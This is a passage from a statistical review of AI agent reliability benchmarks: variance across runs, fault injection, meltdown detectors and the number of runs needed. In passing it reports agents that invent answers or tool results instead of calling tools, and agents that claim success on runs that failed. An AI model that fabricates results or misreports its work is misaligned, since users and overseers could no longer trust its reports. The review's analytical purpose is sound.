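GPT-5 became more erratic from level 1 to level 3. Its within-task variance rose by about three-quarters, while its total variance stayed near 0.25. The variance amplification factor, as defined, would be 0.86 here (0.160/0.185), wrongly indicating that its results had become steadier. GPT-4o became less erratic because it failed nearly every level 3 question on nearly every run.

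These results fit the rise and fall described above, but they don't isolate the effect of length. Higher levels are also harder in other ways, and level 3 has only 26 questions. Any run that hit a 120-second time limit counted as wrong, which probably affects longer tasks most.

Of the six rows, GPT-4o on level 3 is the least reliable by intraclass correlation (the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks) but the most reliable by outcome consistency. This happens because when an agent fails almost every task, its results hardly differ from task to task, so even a little run-to-run variation makes up a large share of the total variance. Intraclass correlation is useful for judging whether a benchmark separates easy questions from hard ones for a given agent, but it is a poor measure of how erratic the agent is.

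The correlation is also overestimated when there are few runs per task. Luck alone makes observed pass rates differ between tasks, which adds the within-task variance divided by the number of runs to the estimated between-task variance. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task has a true correlation of 0, but the estimate from three runs per task would be about 0.25. GPT-4o's correlation on level 3 fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. The researchers attribute the fall to regression to the mean, but this bias is large enough to explain all of it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* uses an estimate corrected for this bias.

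*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* also covers how rare, severe failures can inflate the variance in tests that give a score instead of a pass or a fail. Suppose 19 of 20 runs score about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one run crashes and scores 0. The crash accounts for over 90% of the variance (our arithmetic). The paper therefore also reports the variance among genuine attempts only. For the refund agent, this would help distinguish variation caused by occasional payment tool outages from variation caused by the model applying the policy differently each time.

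### Longer runs of the same task

Comparing long and short runs of the same task can separate the effect of run length from that of task difficulty. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* with models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, usually running each task at least 30 times. Their tasks included GPQA science questions and SWE-bench software issues. For SWE-bench, they recorded which unit tests the agent's code passed.

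They divide a model's error into *bias*, which is the same on every run, and *variance*, which changes between runs. Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance. For results that either pass or fail, with squared error, it is

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

The ratio is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would have been a pass on another run of the same test (our derivation). An agent that passes each test 99% of the time scores 0.99 and one that always fails scores 0, so a high value isn't necessarily bad, despite the name "incoherence".

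Across tasks, errors were more incoherent where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those tasks were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues split each task's runs at their median length. The longer half had clearly higher incoherence on both benchmarks but about the same accuracy. At the same error rate, higher incoherence means more within-task variance, so the longer runs were more erratic. Some of the variation on GPQA may have come from the different example questions in each run's prompt.

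The extra length may not have caused the extra variation. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell. A likely explanation is that uncertainty makes a model both take longer and produce different results across runs.

Based on this trend, Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of more capable AI on harder tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is a large extrapolation from benchmark errors, especially since a longer reasoning budget reduced the incoherence.

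### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) spread a task over a longer conversation without changing its content. They used 600 instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing a Python function, querying a database or solving a word problem. In one condition, the model received the whole instruction at once, and in another, a simulated user revealed it one piece at a time. The researchers tested 15 models, with ten runs per instruction in each condition.

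The average score was 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces. The models kept 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces in a single message, so rewording wasn't the main reason for the drop. Laban and colleagues defined *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points. *SeDT* (2026) calls this an "unreliability explosion" and proposes a remedy.

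These measures exaggerate the contrast because four of the six kinds of task are scored either 0 or 100. The first three rows below follow a worked example by Laban and colleagues, and we added the last row and the last column.

| Ten tasks, ten runs each | Pass rate | Aptitude | Unreliability | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine always solved, one never | 90% | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Six always solved, four never | 60% | 60 | 0 | 0 |
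| Nine solved on six or seven runs, one never | 60% | 90 | 90 | 0.20 |
| Nine solved on three runs, one never | 27% | 90 | 90 | 0.19 |

A model whose pass rate dropped from 90% to 27% could therefore keep all its aptitude. A small loss of aptitude means only that the model still succeeds sometimes, perhaps much less often than before. The rise in unreliability is still evidence that results vary between runs, because tasks that the model failed on every run would have lowered its aptitude instead.

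Lowering the temperature didn't solve the problem. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received complete instructions. When the instructions came in pieces, unreliability was still about 30 points, even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature zero. Laban and colleagues attribute this to the knock-on effect of single changed tokens, described earlier.

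The researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both models became unreliable with just two pieces, but adding more pieces, and so more turns, had little further effect. The cause therefore seems to be missing information rather than the length of the conversation. The models often gave a full answer too early, guessed the missing details, and then relied on that answer even after the user had supplied those details. Performance didn't drop when the task was to translate a document a few sentences at a time, because the models could translate each part without knowing the rest.

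These results come from simulated chats with models from 2025 or earlier, not from agents that work through a task with tools. A refund agent could have the same problem when a customer mentions halfway through the conversation that the item was a gift. When the user repeated every detail in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%, but it scored 93% when it had the full instruction from the start.

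## Does an agent fail gradually or all at once?

An agent that completes half of the required work on average may finish half of every task, or it may finish half of the tasks and achieve nothing on the rest. A gradual decline in an agent's average results therefore doesn't mean that its individual runs fail gradually. To find out how runs fail, researchers have measured how much of the work a failed run completes, how agents cope when a tool breaks, and whether an agent's actions become disorderly before it fails.

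### Partial credit for unfinished work

Khanal and colleagues' graceful degradation score is $\text{GDS} = \sum_i w_i c_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight of subtask $i$ and $c_i$ is 1 if the run completed it correctly and 0 if it didn't. The weights add up to 1, so a fully successful run scores 1.

In the database task mentioned earlier, a web application fetches a list of orders and then sends a separate query for the items in each one, so 100 orders take 101 queries. The agent scores 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for fixing it, and 0.20 each for keeping the data intact and passing the tests. The value of a partly successful run depends on what happens to its output.

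| What the run achieves | Score | Value as a draft for a programmer | Value if the change goes live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the cause only | 0.25 | Saves the diagnosis | None |
| Finds the cause and writes the repair, but damages the data and fails the tests | 0.60 | Saves the diagnosis and perhaps part of the repair | Negative |
| The same, but passes the tests | 0.80 | The same, but the damage is easier to miss | Negative |
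| Does everything except pass the tests | 0.80 | Saves most of the work | Depends on which tests fail |

Adding up weights assumes that each subtask has value on its own, but damaged data can cancel the value of the repair. The problem is worse for an agent whose actions take effect immediately. If the refund agent's four steps had equal weights, a run that verified the customer, read the policy and sent a confirmation without paying would score 0.75. That customer would be worse off than one who got no reply, because they would stop chasing the money. A shop could avoid such misleading scores by giving zero to any run that fails an essential step, or by subtracting the cost of correcting the mistake.

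### How much do failed runs complete?

Khanal and colleagues report that the gap between this score and the pass rate widens on long tasks, which would mean that agents increasingly produce useful partial work when they fail, but their averages over ten models don't support a steady trend.

| | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean graceful degradation score | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
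| Mean pass rate | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Average score of a failed run (our arithmetic) | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The gap grows up to the third group and then shrinks almost to where it started. It is also a poor measure of partial work, since it can grow simply because more runs fail. The last row therefore gives the average score of the failed runs, which is the gap divided by the failure rate because every successful run scores 1. This average is about a fifth of the available credit or less at every length, so most failures were not near misses.

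Figures for two of the models suggest that many failed runs completed no subtasks. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 failed 18% to 20% of its runs, depending on which of the study's tables one uses, and 11% of its runs ended before it had completed the first subtask. If both figures cover the same runs, more than half of its failures earned no credit. For GLM-4.5 Air, we calculate that the share was at least three-quarters. This looks more like failing all at once than weakening near the end. However, each task has only three to six subtasks, and an agent that gets halfway through the first one still scores zero.

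The study also used the score to compare its two scaffolds on tasks longer than half an hour. No model scored higher with a notepad than without one. Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral 24B from 0.71 to 0.58, while Qwen3 30B and Mistral Nemo lost 0.08 and 0.06. The other six models changed by 0.03 or less, although Khanal and colleagues count two of them as harmed. The scaffold inserted the whole notepad at every step, so runs reached the limit on input tokens sooner. Some of the loss may therefore come from the limit and not from the notes.

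### Breaking tools on purpose

Researchers test graceful degradation in the engineering sense by *fault injection*, deliberately making some tool calls fail. Rabanser and colleagues' *fault robustness* score is the pass rate with faults divided by the pass rate without them, capped as described earlier.

The ratio depends heavily on the baseline. An agent that falls from 80% to 75% scores 0.94, while one that falls from 20% to 15% scores 0.75, although both lost five points. The ratio is capped at 1, so an agent that happens to rise from 20% to 25% with faults scores 1. If faults have no effect on an agent, its uncapped ratio will exceed 1 by chance about half the time, but the capped score will not show this.

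Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes these scores for 15 agents. Eight have a perfect 1.00, and the lowest score is 0.81. The eight include the three least accurate agents, whose accuracy ranges from 17% to 28%. This may be because weak agents mostly solve easy tasks, which need fewer tool calls and so expose them to fewer faults.

Another explanation is that hardly any faults reached the agents. The study sets the fault rate at 20% of calls. In its published pseudocode, however, the testing program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail:

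$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

In a run of ten calls, an agent would then have a 19% chance of encountering at least one fault, compared with 89% if every fault reached it (our arithmetic). In the accompanying text, the agent does the retrying, so the actual program may have differed from the pseudocode. If it followed the pseudocode, the scores mostly reflect the retries built into the test. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the faults they tested cover only a small part of those agents encounter in use, but they conclude that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully. That conclusion is too strong for a test in which most runs may have had no faults.

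### Making sure the fault arrives

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports far greater damage. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When the tools had faults, the average task-completion score fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. The most common outcome was partial degradation rather than complete collapse, occurring in 44% to 71% of cases. Even among cases that ran to the end both with and without faults, the score fell 57%.

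The study also found 55 cases in which the agent never met a fault. In 17 of those, the agent produced a plausible answer without calling any tool. One agent worked out unit conversions from memory and scored 9.3 for completing the task, but only 1.2 for its use of tools. Excluding the cases without faults increases the drop from 60% to 67%. The number of faults that reached the agents, and grading by quality instead of pass or fail, probably explain more of the contrast with Princeton's near-perfect scores than the agents themselves do.

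*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses a more controlled design, in which a fault hits the first call to a chosen tool. It runs each of 30 tasks once without a fault and once with each of the nine types of fault that fits the task. After a *transient* fault, such as a timeout or a locked database, each retry has a 50% chance of working, so an agent that retries up to three times gets past the fault 87.5% of the time. After a *persistent* fault, such as a refused permission, every retry fails. The agent then has to find another route, which every task provides, or report that it can't get the information. An overall ratio would combine the ability to recover by retrying with the ability to handle faults that retrying can't fix, so an agent that blindly retries everything could look robust if most of the faults were transient.

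### ReliabilityBench

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) proposes measuring three kinds of stress together. The *reliability surface* R(k, ε, λ) is pass^k when task descriptions are reworded to degree ε and tools fail at level λ. This could show whether an agent that can handle either reworded tasks or tool faults on their own fails when it faces both.

The experiment used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a program checked the final state of each. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each ran in two scaffolds. ReAct is a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step where the model reflects on its failures. The experiment had three levels of rewording and two levels of faults, λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, with two runs per condition. About 17.5% of tool calls failed at the higher fault level. The study had 1,280 runs in total, including a further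 test of single fault types.

Rewording the tasks lowered Gemini's pass rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. The effect of faults is harder to establish. Gupta reports that faults lowered the pass rate by 7.5 points for ReAct and 10.0 for Reflexion, but rewording lowered it by exactly the same amounts, so one pair of figures may be mislabelled. The test of single fault types also included a mixture of faults, and agents passed 96.25% of those runs. If that test used the original wording, as seems likely from its number of runs, the mixture lowered the pass rate by at most 3.75 points.

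| Faults injected | Pass rate | Successes in 80 runs (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% | 79 |
| Partial responses only | 97.50% | 78 |
| Mixture | 96.25% | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits, where a service refuses requests that come too quickly, do the most harm, but the evidence is only two more failures in 80 runs than with the mixture. The evidence that the simpler scaffold copes better with faults is also weak. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that could easily be chance.

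The study tested only two fault levels, so its results can't show whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. Its "degradation gradient" is the slope between those two points.

### Raising the fault rate in steps

Even a full curve has to be read with care, because a smooth average can come from runs that break at a single moment. Suppose a task needs five calls, the agent recovers from 80% of faults, and one unrecovered fault ruins the run. With these invented numbers, success falls as follows:

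| Calls that meet a fault | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 40% | 66% |

Every failed run failed completely, even though the curve looks like graceful degradation, so a gradual slope doesn't show how individual runs end. A sudden drop in such a curve would show that the agent has a breaking point, such as a fault rate at which its retries use up a limit on steps.

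*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compared an ordinary agent with one whose tool calls pass through a wrapper that verifies them, at low, medium and high fault levels. In a *non-atomic* failure, a call can have some of its effect before it fails, so a simple retry may send the same message twice. When the task involved activating a customer's account, the ordinary agent succeeded 92% of the time at the low level and 64% at the high level, while the wrapped agent stayed at 100%. On an invoice task, the ordinary agent scored 100%, 96% and 96% at the three levels, and the wrapped agent scored 100%, 96% and 100%.

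The same agent degraded badly on one task and hardly at all on the other. The rates are all multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 runs per level, so the small differences on the invoice task may come down to the outcome of a single run. Three levels are also too few to locate a breaking point. The results do support the conclusion that an agent's tolerance of faults depends on whether repeating an action is safe.

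### Faults that give no warning

An error message at least signals to an agent that something is wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares explicit errors from tools with plausible but wrong values. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a wrong value in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Assuming the same false-alarm rate in the faulty trials, we calculate that the faults themselves alerted agents about 88% of the time for explicit errors and 44% for wrong values.

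In the study's control, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Comparing one clean run with one faulty run would therefore show a difference in over a third of cases even if the fault had no effect. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery below this baseline, to 39.9%. The effects of timeouts, changed data formats and corrupted values stayed within the normal variation between runs.

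Whether an agent could have noticed a quiet fault depends on what it saw next. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and outcome but give the agent different evidence. Suppose a tool tells the refund agent that an order cost 80 when it cost 50. The agent may read the correct receipt before it pays, after it pays, or never. If it reads the receipt first and still pays 80, it has failed to use the evidence it had. If it never reads the receipt, more care with the information it had would not have helped, and the fault shows only that the process has no second check.

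### The meltdown alarm

Agents can also collapse when every tool works. Khanal and colleagues call it a "meltdown" when an agent goes from coherent, though possibly wrong, work to looping, contradicting itself or inventing tool results. Their *meltdown onset point* is meant to identify the step where this happens, based on the variety of tools in the last five calls.

The measure of variety is *entropy*. If a share $p_j$ of the last five calls went to tool $j$, then

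$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

H is 0 bits when all five calls use the same tool and rises as they spread over more tools. The alarm goes off when H exceeds 1.711 bits and is also higher than it was five calls earlier. The formula includes a minimum size for this rise, which the study set to zero.

Five calls can be divided among tools in only seven ways, so it is possible to list everything the alarm can detect (our arithmetic):

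| Uses of each tool in the last five calls | Different tools | Entropy | Above 1.711 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 4, 1 | 2 | 0.72 | No |
| 3, 2 | 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.37 | No |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.52 | No |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2.32 | Yes |

The alarm therefore goes off exactly when the agent used at least four different tools in its last five calls and its calls were less varied before. The agents had seven tools, for reading and writing files, listing directories, running commands, searching the web, opening pages and finishing the task. An agent that is programming competently could easily trigger the alarm. Suppose it reads five files, then reads one more, searches the web, opens a page, writes a fix and runs the tests. The entropy of its last five calls rises from 0 to 2.32 bits, and the alarm signals a meltdown just as the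 agent moves from studying the problem to solving it.

An agent that calls the same tool repeatedly has an entropy of zero, so the alarm never detects the most familiar kind of breakdown. Such repetition lowers entropy even when the calls vary slightly, although Khanal and colleagues write that it pushes entropy above the threshold. The study's limit on identical calls also stopped many loops from developing. The o3-mini agent that described its vending-machine actions in text for about 1,300 messages made no tool calls, so its entropy could not have been measured.

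The alarm's thresholds also lack validation. The study describes a plan to label 50 runs by hand and choose the thresholds that best separate meltdowns from other runs. The published thresholds, 1.711 and zero, are not among the candidate values in that plan. They were set automatically from 1,590 runs on short tasks, and the table for comparing the alarm with human labels is blank. The study therefore doesn't show what share of the alarms were real meltdowns, or how many meltdowns the alarm missed.

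### Do the strongest models melt down most?

On the longest tasks, the alarm went off in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs, 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, and at most 4% of any other model's. These two models also had the highest graceful degradation scores, a combination Khanal and colleagues call the "MOP paradox". They suggest that strong models attempt ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control, while weak models follow simple routines.

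The alarm detects a switch to a varied set of tools, so the result means that DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 made that switch more often. The switch might be a sign of confusion, but it might equally be how they succeeded. The pass rate of the flagged runs would settle this, but the study doesn't report it. If DeepSeek V3's flagged runs passed as often as its others, about four in five of its "meltdowns" were successes.

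A model's ability is also only loosely linked to how often it sets off the alarm. Kimi K2.5 had the same 79.8% pass rate as DeepSeek V3 on the longest tasks, but set off the alarm in only 4% of runs. GLM-4.5 Air, the fourth strong model, never set it off on those tasks.

Run length probably matters too. The alarm compares two separate groups of five calls, so runs shorter than ten calls can't trigger it, and longer runs give it more chances to trigger. An agent that gives up after six calls would count as free of meltdown, as would one that keeps reading the same directory with slightly different arguments until it runs out of steps.

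### Alarms for loops and false success

Alarms in everyday use mostly detect repetition or excessive length. LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for building agents, stops a run after 25 steps unless the developer changes the limit, according to *The cognitive companion* (2026). Microsoft's AutoGen lets developers limit messages and tokens, and the coding agent OpenHands uses rules to detect five patterns of stagnation. A step limit eventually stops any loop, but it also stops healthy runs that need more steps.

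Rules that detect only identical calls miss many loops. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, as many as 22.2% of the trials with a fault included at least three consecutive calls to one tool, but the agents seldom repeated a call exactly. Some of those repeats were presumably sensible retries, so counting them isn't enough to identify a breakdown.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) trained a small model to detect when an agent operating a computer is stuck, using the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. On held-out data, with GPT-5.2's labels taken as correct, 91.0% of the detector's alarms were right and it found 92.0% of the stuck cases. Two separate rounds of labelling by GPT-5.2 agreed with each other only slightly more than the detector agreed with GPT-5.2, so the detector closely reproduces GPT-5.2's judgement. The result does not show how often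 a human would agree.

Some failed runs show no visible collapse because the agent reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests two detectors for such runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. One uses word statistics and decision trees, and the other uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the trajectory. When each could flag 5% of runs for human review, the first caught 51% of the false successes and the second only 6%. The paper concludes that neither is precise enough to use without human review. Any alarm based on disorder can miss these runs, since an agent can use its tools in an orderly way and still be wrong about the result.

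### What happens after a restart?

Khanal and colleagues propose responding to an alarm by saving the work at the last verified point and continuing with an empty context, but they leave testing this to future work. They also recommend splitting long tasks into short segments and restarting the agent for each one. They calculate that this would raise the success rate on the longest tasks to the rate on short ones, a gain of 13 points for DeepSeek V3 and 41.5 for Qwen3 30B.

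The calculation is wrong because a task made of several segments succeeds only if every segment does. The table assumes four independent segments, as the study does elsewhere for long tasks.

| | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed on the longest tasks | 79.8% | 34.3% |
| Claimed for split tasks | 92.9% | 75.8% |
| Four segments, no retries (our arithmetic) | 74.5% | 33.0% |
| Four segments, one retry each (our arithmetic) | 98.0% | 78.6% |

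The benefit here comes from checking each segment and repeating the ones that failed, since splitting a task gains nothing by itself. The last row assumes that the check catches every failure, the scaffold can undo the damage, and a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Agents often fail the same task every time, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

Small field results suggest that interrupting a loop can work. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that runs a genetic-sequencing workflow with an open-weight model. The model tended to repeat a tool call after it had finished, so the scaffold detected the repetition and prompted it to write a summary. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 96% (our arithmetic), and there was no comparison with real runs left uninterrupted. A further test used a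 simulated model programmed to stop looping when prompted, so it confirms that the scaffold's code works but doesn't show how real models respond.

Returning an agent to an earlier point in its run can help more than a reminder. In one example from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent needed to extract information from a file but lacked the software to read it. It tried four approaches that all failed for the same reason, and repeated one command with an identical result. The agent never asked for help, but a scheduled review returned it to an early checkpoint and kept a note of what had gone wrong. It then succeeded using basic shell commands. An alarm triggered by varied tool use could well have failed to go off, because the attempts were so alike.

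*AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment, such as its files, to a chosen checkpoint. It reports higher success rates and more completed checklist items across several models and scaffolds. Restoring the environment matters when the agent has changed something, since clearing the context won't bring back a deleted file. Restoring a checkpoint can't undo some actions, such as a refund or a sent email.

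Such gains don't show whether a restart helps after a particular alarm. Comparing restarted runs with runs that never set off the alarm would be unfair, because the two groups differ from the start. *When to Forget* (2026) avoids this problem by continuing from the same checkpoint after a failure in three ways: with the failed attempts still in the history, with a summary in their place, or with no mention of them. All three versions start from the same state with matched random seeds, and the study compares their final success and token use. The same method could test the meltdown alarm by continuing each flagged run both with and without a restart. If 80% of DeepSeek V3's flagged runs would have passed anyway, restarting them would mostly discard good work.

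## How many runs does a trustworthy figure need?

Many of the figures so far come from three or five runs per task. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. A few runs can show that one agent is much better than another, but it takes thousands to show that an agent fails less than once in a thousand requests.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured how much a benchmark score varies when the agent stays the same. It tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, the recommended one and zero. For each of the twelve combinations, it carried out ten *evaluations*, each consisting of one run on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Most published scores come from a single evaluation.

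The best and worst of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold, for example, averaged 23.9%, but its scores on single evaluations ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. A team that published only the best of those ten scores would have overstated the average by 2.5 points.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairings of model and scaffold and stayed the same in the other two. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score in the nano-agent scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%.

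The researchers also found that two runs of the same task usually first differed at a token within the first 1% of the trajectory. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in the Django web framework, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

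The researchers expect such early differences to matter more on longer tasks, but they didn't test this. How early runs diverge is also a poor predictor of how much their results vary. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, setting the temperature to zero delayed the median divergence from the 5th token to the 56th, but the standard deviation of the score stayed at 1.0 points.

### A steady score from an erratic agent

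A standard deviation of 1.5 points sounds small, and it is easy to conclude that the agent behaves much the same each time. The score is steady mainly because it averages over 500 tasks, so good luck on some cancels bad luck on others. If runs of different tasks are independent,

$$\text{standard deviation of the score} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{within-task variance}}{\text{number of tasks}}}$$

Suppose the agent has an independent 50% chance of passing each of the 500 tasks. The within-task variance is then 0.25, the largest possible, but the standard deviation of the overall score is only 2.2 points. Nearly all evaluations would give a score between 45% and 55%, yet any two of them would disagree on about 250 tasks.

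The formula can also be used to estimate within-task variance from the standard deviation of the total score. A standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a within-task variance of about 0.11, so two evaluations would disagree on roughly 110 of the 500 tasks, even though their total scores would typically differ by less than 2 points (our arithmetic).

In *Claw-Eval*, Ye and colleagues report that the average score of the model MiMo V2 Omni on the 161 general tasks had a standard deviation of just 0.1 points over three trials. But by our arithmetic, the model passed 121 of those tasks at least once and only 84 in all three trials, so 37 tasks had mixed results even though the average barely changed.

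### Telling two agents apart

If scores vary between evaluations with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two identical agents evaluated once each will differ by 2 points or more about 35% of the time, and by 3 points or more about 16% of the time (our arithmetic). A reported gain of 2 or 3 points from single evaluations is therefore weak evidence of progress.

The number of evaluations needed depends on two error rates. The usual choices are a 5% chance of declaring a difference between identical agents and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, known as the *power* of the test. For these choices, the number of evaluations per agent is

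$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one evaluation and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. With $\sigma$ = 1.5 and $\Delta$ = 2, this gives 2 × 2.1² = 8.8, or nine evaluations of each agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gives the following numbers for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations it observed.

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
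|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many evaluations. The formula also assumes the standard deviation is known. Evaluators who have to estimate it from the same evaluations need about ten rather than nine (our arithmetic), and they can't estimate it from a single evaluation.

A smaller benchmark would barely reduce the number of runs here. With 50 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points instead of 1.5, and the test would take 89 evaluations per agent, or 4,450 runs, compared with 4,500 on the full benchmark.

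### Runs of one task belong together

The calculation above answers a narrow question, namely which agent is better on these particular 500 tasks. A company usually wants to know how an agent will do on other tasks of the same kind, and then the choice of tasks is a second source of luck. With N tasks and K runs of each, the standard error of the pass rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{between-task variance} + \text{within-task variance}/K}{N}}$$

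Extra runs shrink only the second term. The table applies this to the mixed agent from earlier, which has a 60% pass rate and a variance of 0.12 both between tasks and within them.

| Test | 95% interval if all runs were independent | 95% interval with runs grouped by task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | ±9.6 points | ±9.6 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | ±4.3 | ±7.4 |
| 100 tasks, 100 runs each | ±1.0 | ±6.8 |
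| 500 tasks, 1 run each | ±4.3 | ±4.3 |

Statisticians call the runs of one task a *cluster*. To get the interval in the last column, evaluators treat each task's success rate as one observation, calculate the standard deviation of these rates, and divide it by the square root of the number of tasks. Treating 10,000 runs of 100 tasks as 10,000 independent observations makes the interval seven times too narrow.

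Treating runs as independent also makes the interval much too narrow on real benchmarks. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% over ten evaluations in nano-agent. If its 5,000 runs were independent, the interval would be ±1.3 points, but grouping them by task gives about ±3.7 (we calculated this from the published standard deviation).

Tasks can also form clusters. The 300 tasks in *Claw-Eval* cover 245 distinct scenarios, because some scenarios appear in both Chinese and English. An agent that misunderstands one of these scenarios will probably fail both versions, so it is safer to count scenarios than tasks.

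When two agents attempt the same tasks, evaluators should calculate the difference on each task first and base the interval on those differences. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both agents, so taking differences cancels much of the random variation from the choice of tasks.

Khanal and colleagues' intervals seem to avoid the problem by accident, because their table apparently counts only one result per task. They give DeepSeek V3's 92.9% on short tasks an interval of ±5.1 points, which is right for 99 independent results, while the full 297 results from three runs of 99 tasks would give ±2.9. All 40 pass rates in the table are also multiples of 1/99, although three runs should usually produce other fractions.

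Pan and colleagues show that ignoring dependence between events can change a conclusion. They analysed reports of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode on California roads. Waymo's rate of these events per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a slope of −0.021 and a standard error of 0.011. That standard error is valid only if the events are independent, but the variance of the monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce. The corrected standard error was 0.016, so the apparent improvement could easily have been chance.

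### Perfect records over a few runs

Three or five runs per task can give a decent average over a hundred or more tasks, but they provide little information about any single task. If an agent succeeds on all $n$ runs of a task, the lowest success rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is $0.05^{1/n}$.

| Successes without a failure | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
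| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

So if a shop lets its agent handle every type of request the agent got right in three runs out of three, some of those will be types it often gets wrong. Evaluators also can't estimate pass^8 directly from five runs, and outcome consistency comes out too high when there are few runs, as explained earlier.

A standard deviation from three evaluations is even less informative, since its 95% interval runs from about half to six times the observed value (our arithmetic). MiMo V2 Omni's standard deviation of 0.1 points was probably that low by luck.

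Combining results across tasks gets more information from a few runs. A *beta-binomial* model assumes that the agent's chances of success on different tasks follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. Each curve has two parameters, which can be estimated from the average score and its standard deviation. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, with a mean of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the estimates are 0.34 and 0.65, which put most tasks near 0% or 100%. The model then predicts a pass^5 of 13%, against a measured 15.5%. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, it predicts 51%, against a measured 49.1% (our arithmetic).

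With this curve as the starting point, five successes in five runs of a task imply an 89% chance that DeepSWE-preview succeeds on the next run, which is a more useful estimate than the raw 100%.

The model is much less trustworthy beyond the range of the data. It predicts a pass^100 of about 2% because a beta curve assumes that every task has some chance of failure. A model in which the agent never fails on 10% of tasks could match the same pass rate and pass^5, but its pass^100 would be at least 10%. Five runs per task aren't enough to tell which model is right.

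### When no run fails

Suppose an agent completes n runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

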